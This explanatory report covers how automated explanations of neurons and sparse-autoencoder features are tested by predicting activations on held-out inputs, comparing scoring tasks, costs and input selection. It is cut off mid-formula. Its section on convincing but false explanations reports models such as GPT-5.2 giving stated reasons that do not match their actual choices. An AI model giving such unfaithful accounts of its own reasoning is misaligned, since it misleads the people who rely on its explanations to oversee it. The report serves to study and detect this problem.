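# Testing automated explanations of neural networks by what they predict on new inputs

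## What it means to test an explanation by its predictions

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that uses numbers learned from training data. Engineers can follow every step of the calculation and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. So they ask a second model, the explainer, to write a short description in plain English of what part of the network does or why the network gave that answer. The network being explained is called the subject model.

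Explanations of this kind are now easy to produce, and many are wrong. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the public summary of a project from May 2023, came with explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The vast majority were poor by OpenAI's own scoring. The usual way to test an explanation is to give it to a predictor, a person or another model that uses it to forecast what the subject model will do on new inputs. The researchers then run the subject model on those inputs and compare its behavior with the forecast. Papers also call the predictor a simulator or a scorer.

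### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every token, each of the model's neurons combines numbers from earlier in the calculation into one number, its activation. When the activation is high, researchers say the neuron fires.

Collecting the texts that activate a neuron often doesn't reveal what the neuron does, because the texts have no clear common theme. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

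A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers z that one layer of the subject model produces at a token and turns it into a much longer list h in which nearly every entry is zero. From h it builds ẑ, a copy of z. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁. The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises many large entries in h, and α sets the balance between them. Each position in h is a feature, and its value at a token is that feature's activation.

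At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It had 16 million features, too many to label by hand. Neurons and features can be tested the same way because each gives one number per token, so this report uses "unit" for both.

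### An explanation as a rule

The explanation "this unit responds to legal language" is vague until someone treats it as a rule that activation will be high on legal language and low on everything else. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI views an explanation this way, as a classifier that sorts texts by whether they contain the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a strict version, in which the neuron must activate on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. By that standard, even OpenAI's highest-confidence explanations had high error rates.

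The test needs held-out inputs, which the explainer did not use. An explainer can write a description to fit the activations it has seen on some texts, so a good fit to those texts is not evidence that the description holds for others.

An explanation of a unit predicts its activation on a given input, while an explanation of a model's behaviour predicts the model's output, such as an answer or a diagnosis. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader relying on that explanation would expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well, and can check by asking it. Explanations of behaviour usually come from the subject model itself, and testing them doesn't require access to its internals.

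An explanation can predict a unit's activations accurately and still leave the unit's effect on the output unknown. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" predicts the activations equally well in both cases.

### The word "stop"

The field's standard small example goes back to the OpenAI project. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. EleutherAI describes the unit as a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

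Suppose that every excerpt the explainer saw happened to contain "don't stop". It might reasonably propose "the word stop", or it might propose "stop after don't". Both descriptions fit all the excerpts, and both are wrong. Four new sentences bring this out:

| New sentence | What the feature does | Prediction from "the word stop" | Prediction from "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop reading. | fires | fires | fires |
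| The rain won't stop. | fires | fires | stays off (wrong) |
| The bus stop is closed. | stays off | fires (wrong) | stays off |
| Tell them to stop. | stays off | fires (wrong) | stays off |

"Please don't stop reading" is useless as a test because both rules get it right. "The rain won't stop" shows that the narrow rule is wrong. Sentences like the last two, which have "stop" with no negation before it, are needed to show that the broad rule is wrong.

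Researchers measure these errors with recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation, and precision, the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the feature. "The word stop" has perfect recall here, but the feature fires on only two of the four sentences that fit, so its precision is one half. "Stop after don't" has perfect precision and a recall of one half.

The broad error is easier to miss because most text does not contain the word "stop", and the broad rule correctly predicts that the feature won't activate there. Gao and colleagues report that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" scored highly under OpenAI's 2023 method, which compares predicted with real activations token by token. They expect the problem to get worse as features become more specific.

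A better rule would be "stop after a negated verb", which gets all four sentences right. It also covers "can't stop" and "didn't stop", which are not in the table. Gao and colleagues give the triggering phrases as "don't stop" and "can't stop", which is some support for the wider rule, but only testing more sentences could show whether it is right.

### Why a convincing explanation can be false

A wrong explanation can still sound plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had been conflating two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. They hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They worry about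 a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful reason for it, and who would have been better off with an obviously bad explanation.

We should expect such explanations from language models because a model that learns to explain from human examples learns what people find natural to say, and nothing in that training ties its words to its own computation. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. This explanation is coherent, and its background facts are correct. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 said no, although its explanation implies the answer should be yes.

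Newer models can also give explanations that fail to predict their choices. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, again killing the men. The stated principle fits only the first choice, while "spare the women" fits both. Studying the first answer alone could not have revealed this, because both explanations fit it.

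It is less clear how closely an explanation's plausibility tracks its truth on average. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how often people's predictions from it were correct. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and a different measure of faithfulness, which relies on changing activations inside the model, but cautions that the sample was small. Even if the correlation is real, it is not much help in judging a single explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved prediction overall for all 18 models they tested, yet between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five of their predictors to the wrong answer.

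These tests measure simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the subject model's behaviour. This is not quite the same as faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation describes the model's actual process. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no person could predict anything from it. It matters more that an explanation can yield correct predictions while describing the wrong process, just as two programs can return the same sums by different methods. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that hides this problem, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. OpenAI concedes that its high-scoring explanations may do very badly on unusual text, because they describe only a correlation.

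A correct prediction supports an explanation mainly for the kind of input tested. A wrong prediction is stronger evidence against it, though not always decisive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a verdict from a single run is unreliable. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

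### From human subjects to language models

The test predates the models that now carry it out. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that interpretability research rested on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed several experiments, including forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must work out what change to the input would produce a different one.

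Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a flaw in earlier forward simulation tests. Three studies had asked participants to predict a model's output on the same inputs that the explanations were about, and many explanations reveal that output. In Hase and Bansal's version, participants studied 16 examples of a classifier's behaviour, predicted its output on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again, so any improvement had to come from the explanations. The test inputs included equal numbers of the classifier's mistakes and successes, so participants gained no advantage by simply giving the correct answer. For the counterfactual test, they showed participants an altered input and asked what the model would do with it, and later work has mostly kept that form.

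Across 2,166 responses on film reviews and census records, only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped in any test. LIME, which approximates a model near one input by a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points. Showing participants a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9 to 10 points. The margins of error were nearly as large as these gains, so the other methods may have had effects that the study was too small to detect. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that participants' ratings of the explanations predicted who would answer correctly.

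Studies with human participants are slow and expensive. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced the participants with a language model, T5, and checked the substitution with two human experiments. They also estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset and 97 per cent in another. To correct for this, they measured the benefit of an explanation separately for cases that leak the answer and cases that do not, then averaged the two figures.

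In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write explanations and to predict from them. It now had to predict a neuron's activation instead of a classifier's output. Anthropic applied the same kind of test to features that autumn. Cost soon became a minor obstacle. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) paid about seven dollars to run 24,560 experimental settings with a small OpenAI model as the predictor. They regard such predictors as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth paying for, not as a replacement for those studies.

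### The order of operations

Details vary a good deal between papers, but a full test runs in this order:

1. The explainer sees some inputs together with the subject model's activations or outputs, and proposes an explanation, say "the word stop".
2. The experimenter chooses held-out inputs. Some of them should be able to prove the explanation wrong, as "The bus stop is closed" can.
3. The predictor receives the explanation and the inputs, but not the results, and makes its predictions. One prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) consists of little more than a feature description, a batch of texts and a request for one number from 0 to 10 per text.
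4. The experimenter runs the subject model on the same inputs and observes what it does.
5. A score expresses how well predictions and observations agree, ideally beside the score that the predictor gets without the explanation.
6. The explainer sees the failures and revises. "The word stop" might become "stop after a negated verb".

The revised explanation then needs fresh inputs. The bus stop sentence has helped to write it, and so can no longer test it.

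## How one model writes an explanation and another predicts from it

OpenAI's 2023 project introduced the standard procedure, and most later tests of neurons and features are variations on it. GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and made predictions from them. The model being explained was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

### Explain, simulate and score

The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. Before giving the activations to GPT-4, they set negative values to zero, scaled the rest to run from 0 to 10 and rounded them to whole numbers, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). GPT-4's prompt listed the text one token per line with the activation beside it, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023)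 describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

In the prediction step, which researchers call simulation, GPT-4 received its explanation and new excerpts without activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. For example, given the explanation "stop after a negated verb" and the sentence "The rain won't stop", a good simulation gives "stop" a number near 10 and every other word 0. The score is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if the simulation is no better than chance. The test excerpts were either five random ones or a mixture of five random ones and five with high activations.

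The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, and deeper layers scored lower. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reports that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 did not explain many of the interesting neurons well.

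OpenAI also hired contractors to write explanations. Theirs scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, which suggests that a more skilled explainer could have closed only part of the gap.

The neurons themselves may cause much of the trouble, since many respond to several unrelated things. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to find something easier to explain. They took a random weighted combination of the neurons in one layer and had GPT-4 explain and simulate it. Then they adjusted the weights to bring the real activations closer to the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The comparison favors the combinations, because the researchers had tuned them to raise this score. Still, when a unit could be explained well,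 GPT-4 was evidently able to write the explanation and predict activations from it.

The project also compared GPT-4 with a token lookup table, which contains no explanation. The table stores a neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary and predicts that average wherever the token appears. For a neuron that fires on "don't stop", the table would hold a middling value for "stop" and would predict the same value in "bus stop". If the table predicts a neuron well, the neuron responds to single words and an English description adds little. A neuron that the table predicts badly may depend on context, and OpenAI's researchers used the comparison to find such neurons, including some for similes. They also had GPT-4 write explanations from the table's top entries and compared these with explanations written from whole excerpts.

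The layout of the evidence also affects the score, at least with a weaker explainer. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-per-line list with the plain excerpt followed by its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average simulation score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the margin of error, so GPT-4 could apparently find the pattern in either format.

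### Explaining features by the million

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders, which have far too many features for GPT-4 to simulate each one at a reasonable price. They first ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through the subject models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

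Even with that much text, 30 per cent of the features in a Gemma autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15 per cent never fired. This was partly because the passages were short. With passages of 1,024 tokens, only 5 per cent of features never fired. The choice of text also mattered. On a collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, just 1 per cent never fired, even with short passages.

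The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, was given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature was active. Each excerpt had its activating tokens marked and was followed by a list of their activation strengths. With excerpts this short, explaining a million features cost about $200, but Paulo and colleagues expect poor explanations for features that depend on longer stretches of text. Giving the explainer more than 40 excerpts did not improve the explanations, and neither did asking it to reason step by step before answering. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, step-by-step reasoning made explanations vaguer because the model focused on irrelevant details.

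The choice of which 40 excerpts to show matters more. OpenAI had used only the excerpts with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling at random from all excerpts that activated the feature, and with sampling equally from each tenth of the activation range. They scored the explanations partly by detection, in which the predictor predicts whether a whole text activates the feature. Guessing is right about half the time. Median accuracy was 0.72 for explanations written from the top excerpts and 0.74 for both alternatives.

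The average difference is small, but the difference for a single feature can be large in either direction. One feature fires on "buffer" and on related forms such as "buff" and "Buffy". The explainer's description from the top excerpts, a buffer that separates or protects things, scored 0.74. Its description from the whole range also covered the colloquial uses and the television character, and scored 0.93. For another feature, the description from the top excerpts was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89. The description from the whole range was a vague statement about tokens near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54, barely above guessing.

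In general, explanations from top excerpts were better than those from the whole range at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but worse at recognising weak activations. In terms of the "stop" example, explanations from top excerpts tend to be too narrow, and those from the whole range too broad.

Weak activations can together account for much of a neuron's effect on a model's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in an image classifier by switching off each neuron in turn. The 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect on the classifier's performance, and the top tenth accounted for 31 per cent. If language models behave similarly, an explanation of the top excerpts describes a small part of what a unit does.

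Explaining features instead of neurons made a larger difference than any of these choices. Paulo and colleagues ran the same pipeline on Gemma's neurons, counting only the 32 most active at each token to make them as sparse as features. The neuron explanations reached a median detection accuracy of 0.59, compared with 0.74 for the feature explanations.

### Cheaper prediction tasks

In simulation, a model must predict a feature's activation at every token, yet a typical feature is off at nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that most of the variation in a feature's activity comes from whether it is on, so they treated an explanation as a classifier and designed four tasks to test it that way. They tested each explanation on 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not.

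**Detection.** The predictor receives the explanation and five texts in shuffled order, and answers 1 for each text it expects to activate the feature and 0 for the others. It doesn't have to identify the activating token, so an explanation can pass if it describes the right kind of text but the wrong word in it. The answers also depend on how the predictor interprets loose wording. For example, one demonstration in the prompt describes a feature for "American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answer gives 1 to a text about a tackle and a guard but 0 to one about a defensive end, although all three are football positions.

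In **fuzzing**, the predictor again sees texts, but with some tokens marked, and judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. In EleutherAI's original design, five of every seven activating texts had marks on the tokens that activated the feature, and the remaining two had marks on other tokens chosen at random.

Fuzzing can miss errors about context. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature explained as linking verbs that introduce further details about a subject, often in formal or descriptive writing. The feature fires on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because...". The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the predictor could recognize the marked words as linking verbs. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs also occur in many kinds of text that don't activate the feature.

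The marks also reveal part of the answer. An explanation about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the predictor only had to recognise that the marked text was a web address, whereas in simulation it had to work out which part of the address would activate the feature, information that wasn't in the explanation.

Fuzzing calls for caution for other reasons too. EleutherAI found that its predictor almost never rejected wrongly marked examples, even though the wrong marks fell on random tokens. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored the same explanations in different wordings and measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features rather than from the rewording. Across two subject models, the share was between 0.82 and 0.93 for detection and simulation, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing.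 A fuzzing score may therefore depend heavily on phrasing.

Neither detection nor fuzzing tests whether an explanation predicts how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* constructed 80 artificial features with known rules, such as high activation in one kind of scene, medium in another and none in a third. For each feature, it wrote a correct explanation and one that swapped high and medium. With yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scoring, the correct explanation scored higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. It scored higher for 67 when the score used rounded activation sizes, and for all 80 with the paper's own method, which preserves the difference between high and medium activations. The experiment tests only the kind of error that yes-or-no tasks cannot detect, so it does not show how common such errors are in real explanations.

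**Surprisal.** Here the predictor gives no answer at all. The researchers measure how much easier the explanation makes it for a language model to predict the text itself. For a text x and an explanation z, they compute

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the text and z₀ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". The result is positive if the explanation makes the text more predictable, and it should be larger for texts that activate the feature. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one.

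**Embedding** scoring uses a small model of 400 million parameters to turn the explanation and each text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers rank the texts by how similar their lists are to the explanation's, then score the ranking the same way as for surprisal. A model with 7 billion parameters did not do noticeably better.

Surprisal and embedding scores correlate closely with each other (0.79) but only weakly with simulation scores (0.15 and 0.28), probably because both depend on what a text is about. A text on banking resembles a description of banking whichever of its words activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues found an explanation about verbs and prepositions of movement that scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. The activating texts tended to mention movement, but the predictor put the activation on the wrong words, such as "waited".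 A feature for words like "plus" showed the opposite pattern. Its explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence such as "Plus my potato bread I made on the ANZAC Day" does not resemble a description of conjunctions.

The choice of task can change which explainer looks best. Explanations written from top excerpts ranked last on fuzzing and detection but first on embedding.

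### What the tasks cost, and how they compare with human ratings

Simulation can run in two ways. In the all-at-once version, the predictor reads the whole text in one pass and the researchers take its predictions from the probabilities it assigns to each possible number. Companies that sell access to the strongest models usually do not reveal those probabilities. The alternative is to have the model write out its prediction token by token, which is much more expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated these costs for 100 test texts per feature:

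| Task | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding is even cheaper, at about $50 per 100,000 features with an embedding model. Token-by-token simulation costs roughly 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing with the same model, so researchers can afford only a few texts per feature, which makes each score less certain. These are 2025 prices, but the ratios should last longer because they depend mainly on the number of tokens.

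A cheap score is useful only if it tracks something that matters. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 explanations against at least five texts each, 700 texts in all. The scale ran from 1, for an explanation unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that described the activation of the tokens. The rank correlations with these ratings were:

| Task | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
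| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With only 81 explanations, the differences among the top three could easily be due to chance, but the drop from fuzzing to surprisal and embedding is probably real. The rating scale may also favour fuzzing, because it gives its highest grade to explanations that account for the activating tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Agreement with human raters also does not prove accuracy. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since an explanation that scores well on fuzzing and badly on detection has a recognisable fault.

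### Predicting which of two images activates a feature

Image models need a different predictor, one that can apply a description to a picture. Oikarinen and Weng built a version of simulation for them. Their explanations are weighted lists of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. A separate model, SigLIP, estimates the probability that each concept is present in a new image. The simulated activation is the weighted sum

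s(x) = Σ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x),

where x is the image, cᵢ is a concept and wᵢ is its weight. The list can thus express that a neuron responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave the predictor, GPT-5.6-Terra, a simpler question. It received an explanation of a feature and two new images, and had to choose the image with the higher activation. The researchers tested 1,000 features with five pairs each. They picked pairs that the image model represented as similar overall but that differed sharply in the feature's activation, so the predictor could not succeed by noticing, for example, that only one image contained a bird.

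Guessing would be right half the time. Given a text explanation, the predictor was right 59 to 63 per cent of the time on collections of bird and car photographs, and 71 to 74 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a collection with much broader categories. Given strongly activating example images instead of text, it was right 61 to 67 per cent of the time on birds and cars. Adding images with low activation raised this to 68 to 73 per cent, and adding pictures showing the effect of an intervention on the feature raised it by another point or two.

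GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the text explanations from the same strongly activating images, but some of the information in those images was lost when the model put it into words. A low score for a text explanation may therefore reflect the difficulty of describing a subtle visual pattern, even if the explainer noticed it. The forced choice also doesn't test whether the predictor can tell that neither image activates the feature, or how much more strongly one image activates it than the other.

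### How a weak predictor lowers the score of a good explanation

All these scores depend on the predictor as well as the explanation. Suppose that an explanation, correctly applied, gives the right yes-or-no answer on a share a of the test texts, and that the predictor applies it correctly on a share q. If the predictor's slips are unrelated to the explanation's errors, the measured accuracy is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

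The second term accounts for cases where the predictor misapplies a wrong explanation and so gets the right answer. If the predictor applies explanations correctly 80 per cent of the time, a perfect explanation scores 0.80 and one that is right on 90 per cent of texts scores 0.74, so a true difference of ten points shrinks to six. A perfect predictor using an explanation that is right on 80 per cent of texts would also score 0.80, so the score alone does not distinguish an imperfect predictor from an imperfect explanation.

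Real predictors make systematic errors, which can be worse than random ones. A weak model might overlook the condition in the explanation "stop after a negated verb" and predict activation at every "stop". Its predictions would then be the same as those from "the word stop", so the better explanation would score no higher.

Paulo and colleagues measured the effect by changing the explainer while keeping the predictor fixed, and then changing the predictor while keeping the explanations fixed. These are the median scores:

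| Model | Fuzzing, as explainer | Detection, as explainer | Simulation, as explainer | Fuzzing, as predictor | Detection, as predictor | Simulation, as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 | – | – | – |

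Using the small Llama model as the predictor lowered the scores as much as using it to write the explanations. A researcher who saw only a median score of 0.70 could not tell which of the two roles the small model had filled.

The table also shows that a strong predictor helps more on harder tasks. Llama 70B was about as good as Claude at fuzzing and detection, but Claude got higher simulation scores from the same explanations. Claude's simulation scores also agreed better with the other measures. On a sample of 100 features, the correlation between simulation and fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75 when Claude replaced Llama as the simulator, as one would expect if Llama had been adding noise. Human explanations likewise stand out only on simulation, although that comparison covers only 100 features.

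OpenAI's low scores in 2023 were probably due partly to the same problem. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models were better simulators but that none had reached human performance. The results of Lee and colleagues may be another example. They used OpenAI's original prompt to explain GPT-2 XL's more interpretable neurons, and rated GPT-4's explanations 4.37 out of 5 on average and GPT-3.5's 3.49. Yet when a version of GPT-3.5 was the predictor, the two sets scored 0.23 and 0.24 on simulation. The predictor may have been unable to use the extra detail in the better explanations. GPT-4's explanations may also have only sounded better, or differences between the two samples of neurons may have hidden a real gain.

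The choice of predictor can change the size of a scientific finding as well as a score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that the features contributing most to a model's representations were harder to explain than the rest. The gap in accuracy was 11.3 percentage points when Mistral-7B, a small open model, both wrote the explanations and made the predictions. It was 4.0 points when GPT-5.6 Sol predicted from the same explanations, and 18.8 points when GPT-5.6 Sol did both. The gap existed in every combination, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the explanations and which made the predictions.

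A predictor can also make an explanation seem better than it is. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and predictor should be different models, because two copies of one model may share a misunderstanding, or even a code that means nothing to people. An explanation could then lead to accurate predictions and still mislead a human reader. OpenAI had used GPT-4 in both roles, and checked for this problem by asking people to compare explanations. People preferred the ones with higher scores. This makes it unlikely that a private code explains the high scores in general, but the two copies could still share a misunderstanding about a particular neuron.

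Comparisons are safest when the predictor stays the same throughout. EleutherAI found that scores from small and large predictors correlate across explanations, so a small model can still help sort better explanations from worse ones, even if it scores them all too low.

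## Choosing the inputs on which an explanation is tested

If a test contains no inputs on which a false explanation is wrong, the explanation gets a high score however good the predictor is. For example, if a neuron activates on "stop" only after a negation, the explanation "the word stop" is false, but it fits perfectly on any collection of texts in which every "stop" follows a negation.

Researchers test an explanation on the text excerpts that activate a unit most strongly, on random text, on excerpts sampled from every level of activation, or on new inputs written to fit or nearly fit the explanation.

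### Excerpts from a corpus

Testing an explanation on top-activating excerpts shows whether it covers a unit's strongest responses. This test is poor at revealing that an explanation is too broad, because the unit is active in every excerpt. It can also fail to reveal that an explanation is too narrow if the explainer worked from similar excerpts. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on top excerpts would have hidden how badly the explanations they generated from top excerpts performed on weaker activations.

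Random text is a weak test of an explanation because it rarely activates the feature. By one estimate, a sparse autoencoder feature is active in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts, so 10,000 random texts would contain less than one activating text on average. The explanation "this feature never fires" would be right about nearly all of them.

OpenAI's top-and-random sampling, which mixed five top excerpts with five random ones, was a compromise. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for it. The first is that most neurons activate so rarely that random excerpts don't give a representative sample of their activity. The second is that a neuron with several unrelated roles may have no simple explanation, in which case the top excerpts at least show how the method would perform on units with a single role. The mixture also makes scores less noisy when researchers can test only a few excerpts.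 But it biases scores towards performance at the two ends of the activation range, since the unit activates most strongly in half the excerpts and is probably inactive in most of the others.

Studies with human raters have a similar problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) that the results of such studies are unreliable because they typically cover only the highest-activating inputs. In their own study of image models, raters looked at 90 images per neuron and marked whether each one contained the concept named in the explanation.

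Sampling from every level of activation removes this bias, though low accuracy on weak activations does not always mean the explanation is bad. EleutherAI suggests that weak activations tend to have less to do with a feature's main concept. Sampling by level also does not improve the non-activating texts that make up the other half of the test, and Paulo and colleagues say the choice of those texts still needs work.

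### An explanation as a set of strings

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, describes a test that looks for both kinds of error directly. It treats an explanation E as the set of strings that E picks out, written ⟦E⟧. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000" and "2003" but also "the year before 2002". Such sets are infinite, so the researchers approximate them with short lists. For a neuron a and a collection of test strings Q, the explanation then makes this claim about every string q in Q:

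a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧,

where a(q) is the neuron's highest activation on any token of q. Q also has to include strings outside the set, such as "pizza" or "$5.75".

The explanation can fail in two ways. A Type I error, which lowers precision, occurs when the explanation predicts activation but the neuron stays off, as it does on "2001". A Type II error, which lowers recall, occurs when the neuron activates on something the explanation does not cover, such as "pizza".

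The researchers built a separate set of sentences for each type of error. To look for Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one into a sentence. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each sequence fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

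They applied the test to 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 under OpenAI's method. (They count about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI's announcement gave just over 1,000.) Average precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), averaged 0.56. Even for these explanations, among the project's best, the neuron stayed off for about a third of the strings that should have activated it according to the explanation. They also intervened on neurons to test whether the explanations predicted effects on the model's output, with more discouraging results.

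The correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1, so in this sample an explanation that scored 0.95 was no more likely to be correct than one that scored 0.82. Every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over so narrow a range is usually weak, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI's score is worthless.

The results also depend on the zero threshold, which counts any activation above zero as active. Any positive activation outside the explanation therefore counts against it, although OpenAI had said only that explanations scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. This makes the test strict on recall but lenient on precision, since even a barely active neuron counts as a success on an input that fits the explanation.

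Some of the errors point to a better explanation. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that didn't activate it had no "on" before them. GPT-4 had apparently missed that the preposition was part of the pattern. Most Type II errors were harder to repair because they involved inputs with no clear relation to the explanation. These inputs often formed a coherent concept of their own, though, as one would expect of a neuron with several roles.

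### Why random excerpts rarely refute an explanation

Huang and colleagues show with a small calculation how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. The five top excerpts all contain "2000" and agree with the explanation. Refuting it takes a random excerpt that contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus does, the probability that at least one of five random excerpts does is

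1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

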